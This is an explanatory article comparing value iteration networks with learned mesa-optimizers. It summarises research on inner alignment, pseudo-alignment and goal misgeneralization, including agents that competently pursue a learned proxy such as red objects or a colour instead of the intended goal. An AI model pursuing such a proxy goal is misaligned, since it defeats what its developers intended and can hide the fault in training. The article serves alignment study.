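# Value iteration networks and mesa-optimization: planning built into a neural network versus planning learned in training

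## What is the difference between a planner that is built in and one that is learned?

A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network whose designers built a planning algorithm into its layers. Training then determines what the network plans for. Tamar, Wu and colleagues introduced the design in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). A mesa-optimizer is a network in which training produced the search algorithm, without designers building in a planning structure. The two may run much the same computation when they choose a move. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, compare them because the goal of a planner written by people might be easier to inspect and set.

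### Planning by value iteration

The standard setting for planning is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one step at a time. The world starts each step in some state s, such as a robot's position on a map. The agent takes an action a, receives a numerical reward R(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). That probability depends only on the current state and action. Probabilities are needed because actions can be unreliable. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes, an old machine painting a clean object succeeds with probability 0.8, misses with probability 0.1, and otherwise covers the object in rusty dust.

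A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, and in a VIN or a mesa-optimizer that rule is a neural network. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, which may mean giving up some reward now. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, planners use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, according to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route is worth slightly more. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Another interpretation of γ, from MIT, is that the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

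The value of a state, V(s), is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there. Value iteration is an algorithm for computing it. It starts from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and then recalculates every state from the current estimates of the states reachable from it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The equation computes a new estimate of V, on the left, from the old one, on the right. The sum averages the old values of all possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is, and the maximum keeps only the best action. As long as γ is below 1, each sweep (one pass over all states) multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the estimates converge on the true values. Once they have converged, the best action in any state is the one that attains the maximum.

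An agent can move left or right in a row of five cells. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in cell 5 and 0 for every other step. Anything outside the row has value 0, reaching cell 5 does not end the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
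| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 1.629 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 1.466 | 1.629 | 2.466 |

In the second sweep, cell 4 gets 0.9, the discounted value of its neighbor. In the third, cell 3 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The goal's effect spreads by one cell per sweep, so cell 1, four moves away, stays at zero until the fifth. A planner that performs a fixed number of sweeps, as a VIN does, can therefore only take account of goals within a limited distance.

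The numbers for cell 5 make sense under MIT's interpretation, in which a state's value after k sweeps is the best discounted reward available with k steps left. An agent in cell 5 with three steps left can collect 1, step back to cell 4, return, and collect another reward worth 0.81, for a total of 1.81. With more sweeps, the five values rise towards roughly 3.45, 3.84, 4.26, 4.74 and 5.26. A planner can often stop well before its values are accurate. Here, the estimates after five sweeps are less than half of those values, but they already give the right directions, because from each of cells 1 to 4 the neighbor on the right has the higher value.

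Value iteration requires R, which specifies what is rewarding, and P, which specifies what each action leads to. A reactive policy uses neither and computes an action from the observation with no planning step. It can still appear to have foresight because, as Tamar and colleagues point out, the learning algorithm has trained it to choose actions with good long-term consequences in the situations it trained on. All the looking ahead happened during training. A VIN does some of it when the network runs, by planning with its own learned versions of R and P.

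### Optimizers, base and mesa

Most of the vocabulary for learned planning comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Planning algorithms fit this definition. In value iteration, the search is the maximum over actions and the objective is the reward function R, both of which appear in the formula.

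A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does not count as an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Filan used this example, which came from Abram Demski, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to argue against definitions based only on results. If a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower without it, then Filan's liver optimizes Filan's bank balance, since Filan could earn nothing without a liver. A definition based on internal workings avoids this problem, but it is hard to apply. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that would let someone tell by inspecting a system whether it was an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it was hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because there was no precise definition and people could learn little from a network's weights.

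"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by what happens inside the network, because behavior in training cannot show whether the network is searching. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, explained on the podcast AXRP that a network that searches and one that follows learned rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then quite differently in new situations.

Training is also a search, carried out by the base optimizer. This is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to improve a score called the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. (The prefix is meant as the opposite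 of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.) The term refers to the whole network and does not imply that there is a second agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN as an example of an agent that is an optimizer by design, because its designers gave it a tree search over predicted future states. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network without that structure could learn a similar algorithm in training. That network would be a mesa-optimizer, even though it would run nearly the same computation. A VIN is also an optimizer by design, but the reward that its search maximizes is still learned in training, which matters for alignment.

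The relation between the two objectives fits in two lines, if one assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, π_θ is the policy those weights produce, and E is an average over situations. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective O_base. The mesa-objective O_mesa appears only in the second line, where it determines the policy. Training scores O_mesa only through the policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same behavior on the training data gets the same score.

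Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the older problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but not beyond it. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching something red would produce the same scores in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects.

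On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger describes a network that trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit and then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might get lost, which is an ordinary failure of skill, or it might find the exit. It might also navigate competently to the arrow, in which case its skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) classes inner alignment failures of this sort as goal misgeneralization, a broader term that does not require the network to contain a search.

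*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a mesa-optimizer could arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word of a text, so the idea is not limited to mazes or reinforcement learning. The usual illustration is human evolution, which selected people for leaving offspring but produced people who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. Hubinger and colleagues also use this analogy, but warn that it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

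### Why training might produce a search

Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. For harder tasks, Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favor a network that searches.

One advantage of search is that it adapts to new cases. A learned rule of thumb has to work in every situation the network might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current situation, and it can do so without further training. Chess, Go and shogi have too many positions for anyone to prepare a response to each, and the best programs for them in 2019 relied on a hand-coded tree search guided by learned heuristics.

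The paper turns this into a small model. It measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so that ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates down to one. Training can spend its power on tuning the network's responses directly, or on producing a network that can search:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

N is the number of task instances, each of which is assumed to need a completely different policy. P is the total optimization power of the training process, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The variable x is the optimization power that the trained network itself applies to each instance, and f(x), which cannot exceed P, is the power training must use to produce such a network. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into direct tuning and is divided among all N instances. The network's own search isn't divided this way because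 it works on one instance at a time. The best value of x, written x*, maximizes the total power applied to each instance.

Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = 100x, so that each bit of search takes 100 bits of training. With N = 10 instances, the expression equals 100 − 9x, which is highest at x = 0, so training should produce no search and give every instance 100 bits of tuning. With N = 1000, it equals 1 + 0.9x, which rises until all the training bits are used at x = 10. Each instance then gets 10 bits from the network's own search, compared with 1 bit if all of training had gone to tuning. The switch happens at N = 100, where a bit of search takes as many bits of training as a bit of tuning for every instance. The switch is abrupt only because f is linear. If each further bit of search takes more training than the last, the best x grows gradually with N.

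"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents the model as a sketch of an argument with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Two of these favour search. Real instances rarely need completely different policies, because a habit that helps in one maze, such as backing out of dead ends, helps in others. Tuning is therefore divided less thinly than the formula implies. The model also treats the tuning that search requires, f(x), as independent of N, on the ground that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. But search works well only if it can accurately predict what each action leads to, and a more varied world takes more training to predict.

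The other reason is compression. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of a very complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that must output a path through one long maze. Listing every turn takes a lot of information, while a general method for finding paths takes fairly little. Strong pressure towards short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. The saving can be large, since value iteration uses the same one-line update for five cells or five million. But the argument applies only when the task has structure that can be compressed, which classifying random noise does not.

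Other pressures work against learning a search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach a network that searches, even if that network would have scored well. Limits on running time also favor answers worked out in advance. Recurrent networks ease this limit because they apply the same weights repeatedly and carry intermediate results forward, so they seem more likely to develop a search. Designers might also reduce the incentive to learn a search by building one in.

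None of this established that mesa-optimizers existed. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected them mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day, and on AXRP Hubinger guessed that most networks then in use did not have this internal structure. He thought even OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level and looked as if it was trying to win, was probably closer to a collection of heuristics. In later experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers found a network that had learned to plan without having a planner built in.

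## How does a value iteration network plan, and what does that gain?

Tamar and colleagues could build value iteration into a network because one sweep over a grid uses the same arithmetic as a convolution followed by a maximum, a standard part of image-recognition networks. A planner made of those parts can learn together with the rest of a larger network. Their paper won a best paper award at NIPS 2016, a major machine learning conference.

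### From observation to action

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid with random obstacles. The network receives the agent's position and a map of the obstacles and the goal, and it outputs one of eight moves. The computation runs in this order:

1. A small convolutional network turns the map into a reward map, with one number for each cell.
2. A convolution combines the reward map with the current value estimates, which start at zero. It produces one map of action values, called a channel, for each action.
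3. At each cell, a maximum over the channels gives the new value estimate.
4. The network stacks the new values with the reward map and repeats steps 2 and 3, for K repetitions in all.
5. An attention step picks out the action values at the agent's own cell, which depend only on the cells nearby, and drops the rest.
6. A small reactive policy, here a single layer, converts those numbers into a probability for each move.

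Steps 2 to 4 are the VI module. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across a map. At each cell it multiplies the numbers in the window by the weights and adds up the results. With a window of 3×3 cells, the module computes:

Q_a(c) = Σ over n of [ u_a(n) R(c+n) + w_a(n) V(c+n) ]

V(c) = max over a of Q_a(c)

Here c is a cell and n runs over the nine positions in the window. Each action a has one kernel, u_a, for rewards and another, w_a, for values. If u_a picks out the cell's own reward and w_a holds the probability that the action leads to each position, multiplied by the discount factor, this is ordinary value iteration.

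The row of five cells needs only two channels, one for moving right and one for moving left. Each channel puts a weight of 1 on the cell's own reward and 0.9 on the value of the neighbor in its direction. With a reward map of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, five repetitions produce the last row of the table. For an agent in cell 1, the attention step then selects 0.656 for moving right and 0 for moving left, so the final layer only has to favor the move with the larger number.

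### What designers fix and what training sets

The designers choose the loop, the maximum, the number K and the layout of the planning space, such as a grid in which moves reach only nearby cells. Training sets the weights of the reward network, the kernels and the output layer. Nobody supplies a reward map. The training algorithm compares the network's move with the correct one, passes the error signal back through the output layer, all K repetitions and the reward network, and uses it to adjust their weights.

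The planning space can differ from the real environment. Tamar and colleagues assume only that solving some decision process would help with the task, and they rely on training to find suitable rewards and transitions. In the grid experiment, most of that learning happens outside the planner. The VI module has 180 weights (ten channels, with two 3×3 kernels each), which it reuses in every repetition, while the reward network has about 4,000.

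The architecture lets the network perform value iteration, but nothing forces the trained weights to do so. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the kernel weights do not have to be probabilities or add up to one. The grid VIN also has ten channels for eight moves, so the channels cannot match the moves one to one. The evidence that the network does plan comes from its performance and from plots of its internal maps. In the example Tamar and colleagues plot, the learned reward is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The resulting values are highest at the goal and rise towards it around the obstacles.

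Obstacles appear in the reward map because the kernels cannot represent them. In a correct model of the grid, moving right succeeds in open space and fails next to a wall. The general design allows transitions to depend on the observation, but the grid version applies the same kernels to every cell of every map, so the agent can walk through walls in its internal model. Training compensated for this by assigning low rewards to walls.

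This works as long as the penalty for entering a wall is larger than the total penalty for the extra steps needed to go around it. Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.01 and entering a wall cell has a penalty of 1. Ignoring discounting, a plan that goes through one wall cell then beats any detour of more than 100 extra steps. Detours are rarely that long on a small map with scattered obstacles, so the plan usually avoids walls as it would if they were solid, but on a large map it might go through them.

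### What built-in planning gained

For the grid experiment, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random maps of each size, with seven shortest routes per map. They trained the networks to copy the moves on those routes and tested them on new maps. K was 10, 20 or 36, depending on map size. One reactive baseline was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) with five convolutional layers, modeled on the Atari-playing network DQN. The other was a fully convolutional network (FCN) whose first layer had filters large enough to span the whole map. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. The prediction error is the share of moves that differed from the demonstrated ones.

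| Map size | VIN success | CNN success | FCN success | VIN error | CNN error | FCN error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

On the smallest maps, planning makes little difference. At 28×28, the VIN fails on 3% of maps and the reactive baselines on about a quarter, even though one baseline, the FCN, copies single moves more accurately than the VIN does. Many of the VIN's errors must be harmless, because if every wrong move ruined the route, its error of 0.11 would let it complete a 20-move route only about 10% of the time. Often several moves are equally good and the demonstration shows only one of them, so a good move can count as an error. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route,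 whereas the reactive networks learn the easy moves and fail at the ones that decide the outcome.

A VIN is also deeper than these baselines, since each repetition acts as another layer, so depth alone might explain the gain. To test this, Tamar and colleagues trained a version for 16×16 maps in which every repetition had its own kernels. This network could still represent value iteration but had to learn each sweep separately. With a fifth of the training data, it succeeded on 91.9% of maps, compared with 98.2% for the standard VIN. With all the data, it reached 95.6%, compared with 99.3%. Reusing one update therefore helps most when data is scarce. But the version with separate kernels did much better than the ordinary CNN's 87.6%, so part of the advantage comes from the depth and layout of the layers.

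Copying an optimal planner makes training easier, because the network sees the right answer at every step. Tamar and colleagues also trained VINs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. Training began with goals one step away and moved them farther away as the network improved. The VIN reached 90.9% on new 8×8 maps, against 86.9% for a CNN. On 16×16 maps, the VIN reached 82.5% and the CNN 33.1%, although the CNN had twice as many training iterations.

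A textbook algorithm can solve all of these grids exactly, and Tamar and colleagues used one to produce the demonstrations. A learned planner is more useful when nobody has a clean map. In another experiment, the VIN had to find routes in overhead photographs of Mars that avoided slopes of 10 degrees or more. It learned from only the photographs and examples of good routes, without elevation data or obstacle labels, and succeeded on 84.8% of new images. An exact planner succeeded on 90.3%, but it used a separately trained obstacle classifier that had learned from labels derived from the elevation data. Where such labels exist, the conventional approach of recognizing obstacles and planning around them in separate steps works better.

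The module can also plan on a simplified version of a problem and leave the details to the reactive policy. In a simulation, a particle with mass and momentum had to reach a goal among obstacles by applying forces. The VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 grid, and a three-layer network turned the values near the particle into forces. After training on 200 layouts, the VIN finished an average distance of 0.35 from the goal on new layouts, compared with 0.59 for a CNN. The gap was smaller on the training layouts, 0.30 compared with 0.39, so most of the benefit was in generalization. The VIN's designers helped it in this experiment by starting its kernels at the correct values for moves on a grid.

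Results were much weaker on WebNav, a task of following links through a website to a page described by a four-sentence query. On a children's version of Wikipedia with over 6,000 pages, the VIN planned over a small graph of the top categories, less than 3% of the site, and added the result to an existing reactive policy. Starting from the root page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, against 1,025 for the reactive policy alone. From random pages, where an agent may first have to go back up and choose another branch, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000, against 304. Tamar and colleagues call this gap significant, but it is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. In preliminary results on the full Wikipedia, the VIN's first choice of link was wrong slightly less often (50.6% against 52.0%), but the right link was missing from its top four more often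 (26.1% against 24.4%).

### Longer routes need deeper networks

Information about the goal spreads by only one cell per repetition, so K must grow with the length of the route. Tamar and colleagues reduced the number of repetitions needed by planning first on a half-resolution map and passing the result to a normal VI module. On 28×28 maps, this hierarchical version used 16 repetitions per module, compared with 36 in the standard VIN, and succeeded 98.1% of the time. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) also used several scales, because the original VIN was impractical for long routes. Its system built its own map from what the agent had seen so far.

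Length also exposes the trouble with representing walls as penalties. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, trained VINs by reinforcement learning and averaged five runs. The VINs reached the goal on 63.6% of 16×16 maps from the original dataset, on 15.6% of newly generated 32×32 maps and on 4.0% of 64×64 maps. Nardelli and colleagues argue that a wall penalty that is high enough for small maps becomes too low when detours get longer. Their alternative, MVProp, removes the option of using penalties:

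V_new(c) = max( V(c), max over neighbors n of [ p(c) V(n) + (1 − p(c)) r(c) ] )

MVProp computes a reward r(c) and a number p(c) for each cell, both between 0 and 1. Where p is near 1, the value of a neighboring cell passes through. Because r cannot be negative, the network can represent a wall only by setting p near 0, which blocks the flow of value. MVProp reached the goal on every test map at all three sizes. It did so by building in more knowledge, namely that moves are deterministic and each leads to one adjacent cell.

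The original VIN also treats every move as available in every grid cell. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that VINs did not fully learn to rule out illegal moves, and that the agent often stopped at a spot that was not the goal but had a higher value than anywhere nearby.

Adding repetitions is not enough, because the error signal used in training can fade as it passes back through them. If the signal shrank by a tenth at each layer, only about 0.02% would survive 80 layers. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) measured the effect on 15×15 mazes, which are harder than maps with scattered obstacles because a winding route can take up to 100 steps. On routes of 60 to 100 steps, a standard VIN's success rate rose from 53% with 20 layers to 69% with 40. With 80 layers it fell to zero, and even on routes of 30 steps or fewer it fell from 99%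 to 0.6%. The Highway VIN, which adds shortcuts that let information skip layers, still solved 91% of the longest routes with 80 layers. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) addresses the same problem by computing the weight adjustments from the equation that the final values satisfy, which avoids going back through every repetition.

Wang and colleagues built a much deeper network, DT-VIN. It computes a separate kernel for each cell from the part of the map around it, so a wall can change where a move leads. It also forces each kernel's weights to be positive and add up to one. During training, DT-VIN receives an additional error signal at intermediate layers, but only those deep enough for information from the goal to have reached the start. The table gives success rates in percent on new mazes, by the length of the shortest route, with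 each network at its best depth. GPPN is a variant of the VIN that replaces the value-iteration update with a more general recurrent one.

| Network | 35×35, 1–100 steps | 35×35, 100–200 | 35×35, 200–300 | 100×100, 1–600 | 100×100, 600–1,200 | 100×100, 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.4 | 0 | 0 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPPN | 95.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 75.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway VIN | 90.7 | 65.5 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 0 | 0 |
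| DT-VIN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 88.7 |

DT-VIN used 5,000 layers on the largest mazes, but depth alone was not enough. When Wang and colleagues gave a 600-layer version the same kernel for every cell, its performance fell sharply, and training failed completely without the rule that weights add up to one. So the version that scaled was closer to true value iteration than the original VIN. DT-VIN also needs more computation, and its training method requires the length of the shortest route for every example, which is easy to get when a conventional planner produces the examples but harder in most other settings. The July 2025 version of the paper adds tests on continuous control and on navigation for a lunar rover.

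### Planning without a known grid

All these networks need a layout of states and moves in advance. TreeQN and similar planners avoid this by predicting which states lie ahead, along with a single reward and value for each, and planning with those numbers. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) argue that relying on these numbers creates a bottleneck, because a network with too little experience predicts them badly and an exact planning algorithm then produces a bad plan. They found the problem in the TreeQN family, but a VIN's reward map also has one number per cell, so a badly learned map could lead to a bad plan in the same way.

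XLVIN, the alternative from Deac and colleagues, represents each state by a long list of numbers and never reduces it to a single value while planning. The component that updates these lists is first trained to imitate value iteration on randomly generated problems, and its weights then stay fixed. With only ten recorded attempts at balancing a pole on a cart to learn from, XLVIN scored 199 out of a possible 200, compared with 117 for a TreeQN-type planner and 105 for a network with no planner. In another test, Deac and colleagues added random noise to the inputs. Exact value iteration was perfect without noise but did worse than XLVIN once the noise grew. This comparison is less clear-cut, because noise of the same size can matter more for a single number than for a long list. XLVIN looks only a few steps ahead because the number of imagined states multiplies with every step, but in these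 tasks looking more than four steps ahead didn't improve results further.

More recent work addresses incomplete information. A standard VIN assumes that the agent can tell where it is and what surrounds it. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents VI²N, which gives extra weight to places where the agent can learn something, so that it reduces its uncertainty before heading for the reward. VI²N outperformed other deep networks on grid navigation tasks with various degrees of visibility. But its size grows with the square of the number of states, and Chen, Buice and Khalvati identify this as an obstacle to using it in large environments in *Factorized Value Iteration Network for Decision Making under Mixed Observability*. Ten years after the original paper, researchers are still developing VINs, but they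 remain a specialized family of planners, mostly for navigation and mostly on grids.

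## Does building the planner in make the system's goal easier to control?

Building the planner in makes a VIN's goal easier to find, because the planner's goal has to come from the reward map. Training still determines what the map contains, so the goal can still be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two possible benefits of what they call hard-coded optimization, in which people write the search and training supplies only the objective. Training might be less likely to produce a separate search, and developers might be able to specify or train the objective directly.

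### Is a VIN a mesa-optimizer?

Under the 2019 definition, a VIN is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues do not mention VINs, but they describe similar systems as having built-in optimization. Besides TreeQN, their examples include Universal Planning Networks, which improve a plan by gradient descent each time they run, and game programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, which searches mainly the most promising sequences of moves.

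If the danger comes from the objective, the origin of the search may not matter. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-objective as whatever objective performed well in training, without programmers specifying it. A VIN's reward map fits that description. Hubinger and colleagues also use the term loosely. When they discuss hard-coded optimization as a safeguard, they write about training "the mesa-objective" of a system whose search is built in.

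One practical difference is that a VI module runs only where its designers put it, while a network that has learned to search might use the same machinery for several purposes, such as predicting another player's moves as well as choosing its own. But a VIN can still have an inner alignment problem, because training scores its moves, not its reward map.

### Does a built-in search stop training from producing another?

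Hubinger and colleagues reason that the more search the designers supply, the less the network has to do for itself. Their model of optimization power does not include a built-in planner, but it is easy to add one that contributes b bits to every task instance:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x + b ]

The best x stays the same, because the built-in planner adds the same number of bits whatever x is. In the earlier example with 1,000 instances, the total was 1 + 0.9x bits, which was highest at x = 10. With a planner that contributes 5 bits, the total is 6 + 0.9x, which is also highest at x = 10. So in the model as it stands, a built-in planner does not make a learned one less likely.

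The result changes if extra optimization becomes less useful as the total grows. Suppose a task needs 8 bits of optimization and gains nothing from more. Without a planner, the network has to supply about 7.8 bits of search itself. With a 5-bit planner it needs only about 2.2, and with a 7-bit planner it needs none, because direct tuning supplies the last bit. Finding the shortest path on a known grid is this kind of task, since a correct plan can't be improved. In chess, by contrast, looking further ahead nearly always helps.

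The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search to explore the moves its network suggests, but the network itself also learned to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its internal activity at one square into the run on the original position.

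The square that stood out in the middle layers was where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply, two moves ahead. Replacing the activity there reduced the correct move's chances, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential of the other squares would have reduced them only to about 37%. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's activity, identified the future move with 92% accuracy.

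This shows that a network can learn some planning of its own even alongside a powerful built-in search. It does not show that Leela looks ahead in every position, because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to require it. Following one good line of moves is also more limited than a search that compares many.

The built-in search may have encouraged the network to learn a search of its own. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that training pushes the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits that the tree search gave each move. A network that can anticipate what the search will find should match those shares better. Researchers would need a similar network trained without the tree search to tell whether it raised or lowered the incentive overall. A VIN might behave differently because its planner is inside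 the network, so a second search would help only with what the first misses.

### Finding the goal in the reward map

In a VIN, developers know from the start where to look for the objective. If a large recurrent network learns to search, nobody knows in advance which of its weights represent the objective, and finding out can take detailed work on the network's internals. For the Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies something like a learned value function that ignores the length of a plan, although the training reward has a penalty for every step.

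The red-door example shows how this could help. Suppose a VIN is trained on mazes where every door is red, then tested on the earlier row of five cells, with the agent in cell 3, a blue door in cell 1 and a red object in cell 5. The table shows the action values at the agent's cell after three repetitions, for two reward networks that training could have produced.

| The reward network responds to | Reward map | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
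|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Doors | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The planner is equally competent in both cases, but in the first it leads the agent to the wrong place. A developer could see the problem before the agent moved, because the reward of 1 is in the red object's cell. The developer could then retrain only the reward network, using maps with blue doors, and leave the kernels unchanged.

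But the fault is visible only in a maze where some doors are not red or some red things are not doors. In the training mazes, both reward networks produce the same reward map, so a developer who inspected only those would find nothing wrong. The developer could try to read the rule from the reward network's weights, but it is an ordinary convolutional network, no easier to understand than others of its size. Building the planner in therefore makes a wrong goal easier to see once someone has thought of the right test.

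Agents without a built-in planner can learn a different goal from the one intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In new mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line lay on the way to the gem. Researchers needed 102 such trials to find out that the agent had learned to follow color more than shape. With a VIN, they could have directly compared the rewards at the two objects.

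Later experiments give researchers more ways to tell the possible goals apart. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which the goal is one of twelve objects, made by combining three colors with four shapes. Some mazes also contain a distractor that doesn't affect the reward. The agents are reinforcement learners based on convolutional networks, but researchers could test a VIN on the same mazes.

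### What the reward map does not settle

A VIN's reward map only has to produce good moves in combination with the rest of the network, so it need not match the rewards in the task. Tamar and colleagues note that the learned rewards are "not necessarily the true rewards". For example, the map can use penalties to represent walls.

Even the signs in the reward map depend on the rest of the network. If training reversed the sign of every reward and of every reward weight u_a in the kernels, their products would stay the same, and so would every value and every move. A VIN that heads straight for the goal could therefore have a reward map with −1 at the goal. The map that Tamar and colleagues plotted had the natural signs, but to be sure how to read a reward map, a developer would need to check the kernels or the value map, which would still be highest at the goal.

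Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ran into a similar ambiguity when they used a VIN in alignment research. They wanted to infer what people want from their behavior, without assuming that people plan well. They simulated agents on 14×14 grids, some optimal and others with biases such as short-sightedness. Then they trained a VIN to reproduce an agent's moves, adjusting both the planner's weights and the rewards it was planning for.

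The VIN that predicted moves best inferred the goal very poorly. When the simulated agent was optimal and the VIN had no prior training in planning, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly on grids with rearranged walls, but planning for the rewards it had inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. When Shah and colleagues first trained the VIN to imitate optimal planning, it predicted 63.6% of moves correctly, and planning for the inferred rewards earned more than 86% of the maximum.

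An agent's behavior alone isn't enough to work out both its planner and its rewards. An agent that maximizes a reward makes the same moves as one that minimizes the negative of that reward, so a method that adjusts both planner and rewards can fit the moves and still get the goal wrong. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the VIN with a fixed value-iteration formula. The inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum for the optimal agent, whose planning the formula matched, but only 8.7% for an agent that chose its moves partly at random.

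Developers who build a VIN for their own use do not need to match anyone else's way of planning, so they could set the kernels to the correct moves, as in the particle experiment, and then keep them fixed. This would remove the doubt about signs, but not the need to represent walls as penalties.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a different safeguard: training the objective to predict the base reward. Training then penalizes a wrong prediction even if it leads to good moves. Their lamp example suggests where this could help. Pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which lights ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses therefore behaves just like one that maximizes lamplight. But the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so a model trained to predict the reward has evidence that it depends on the lamp.

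The VINs that Tamar and colleagues trained have no such safeguard, and adding it to the grid version could make the planning worse. In the 2026 maze experiments, for example, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and receives the usual step reward of −0.1. An accurate map of those rewards would have no special penalty for walls, so a grid VIN would plan routes through them unless its designers also let the kernels vary from cell to cell, as in DT-VIN.

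Predicting the reward would not settle the red-door case either, because redness predicts the reward just as well as doors do in the training mazes. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a learned model of the base objective is still underdetermined outside the training data. Training on mazes with blue doors would help separate the two goals, but it would also help a network without a planner.

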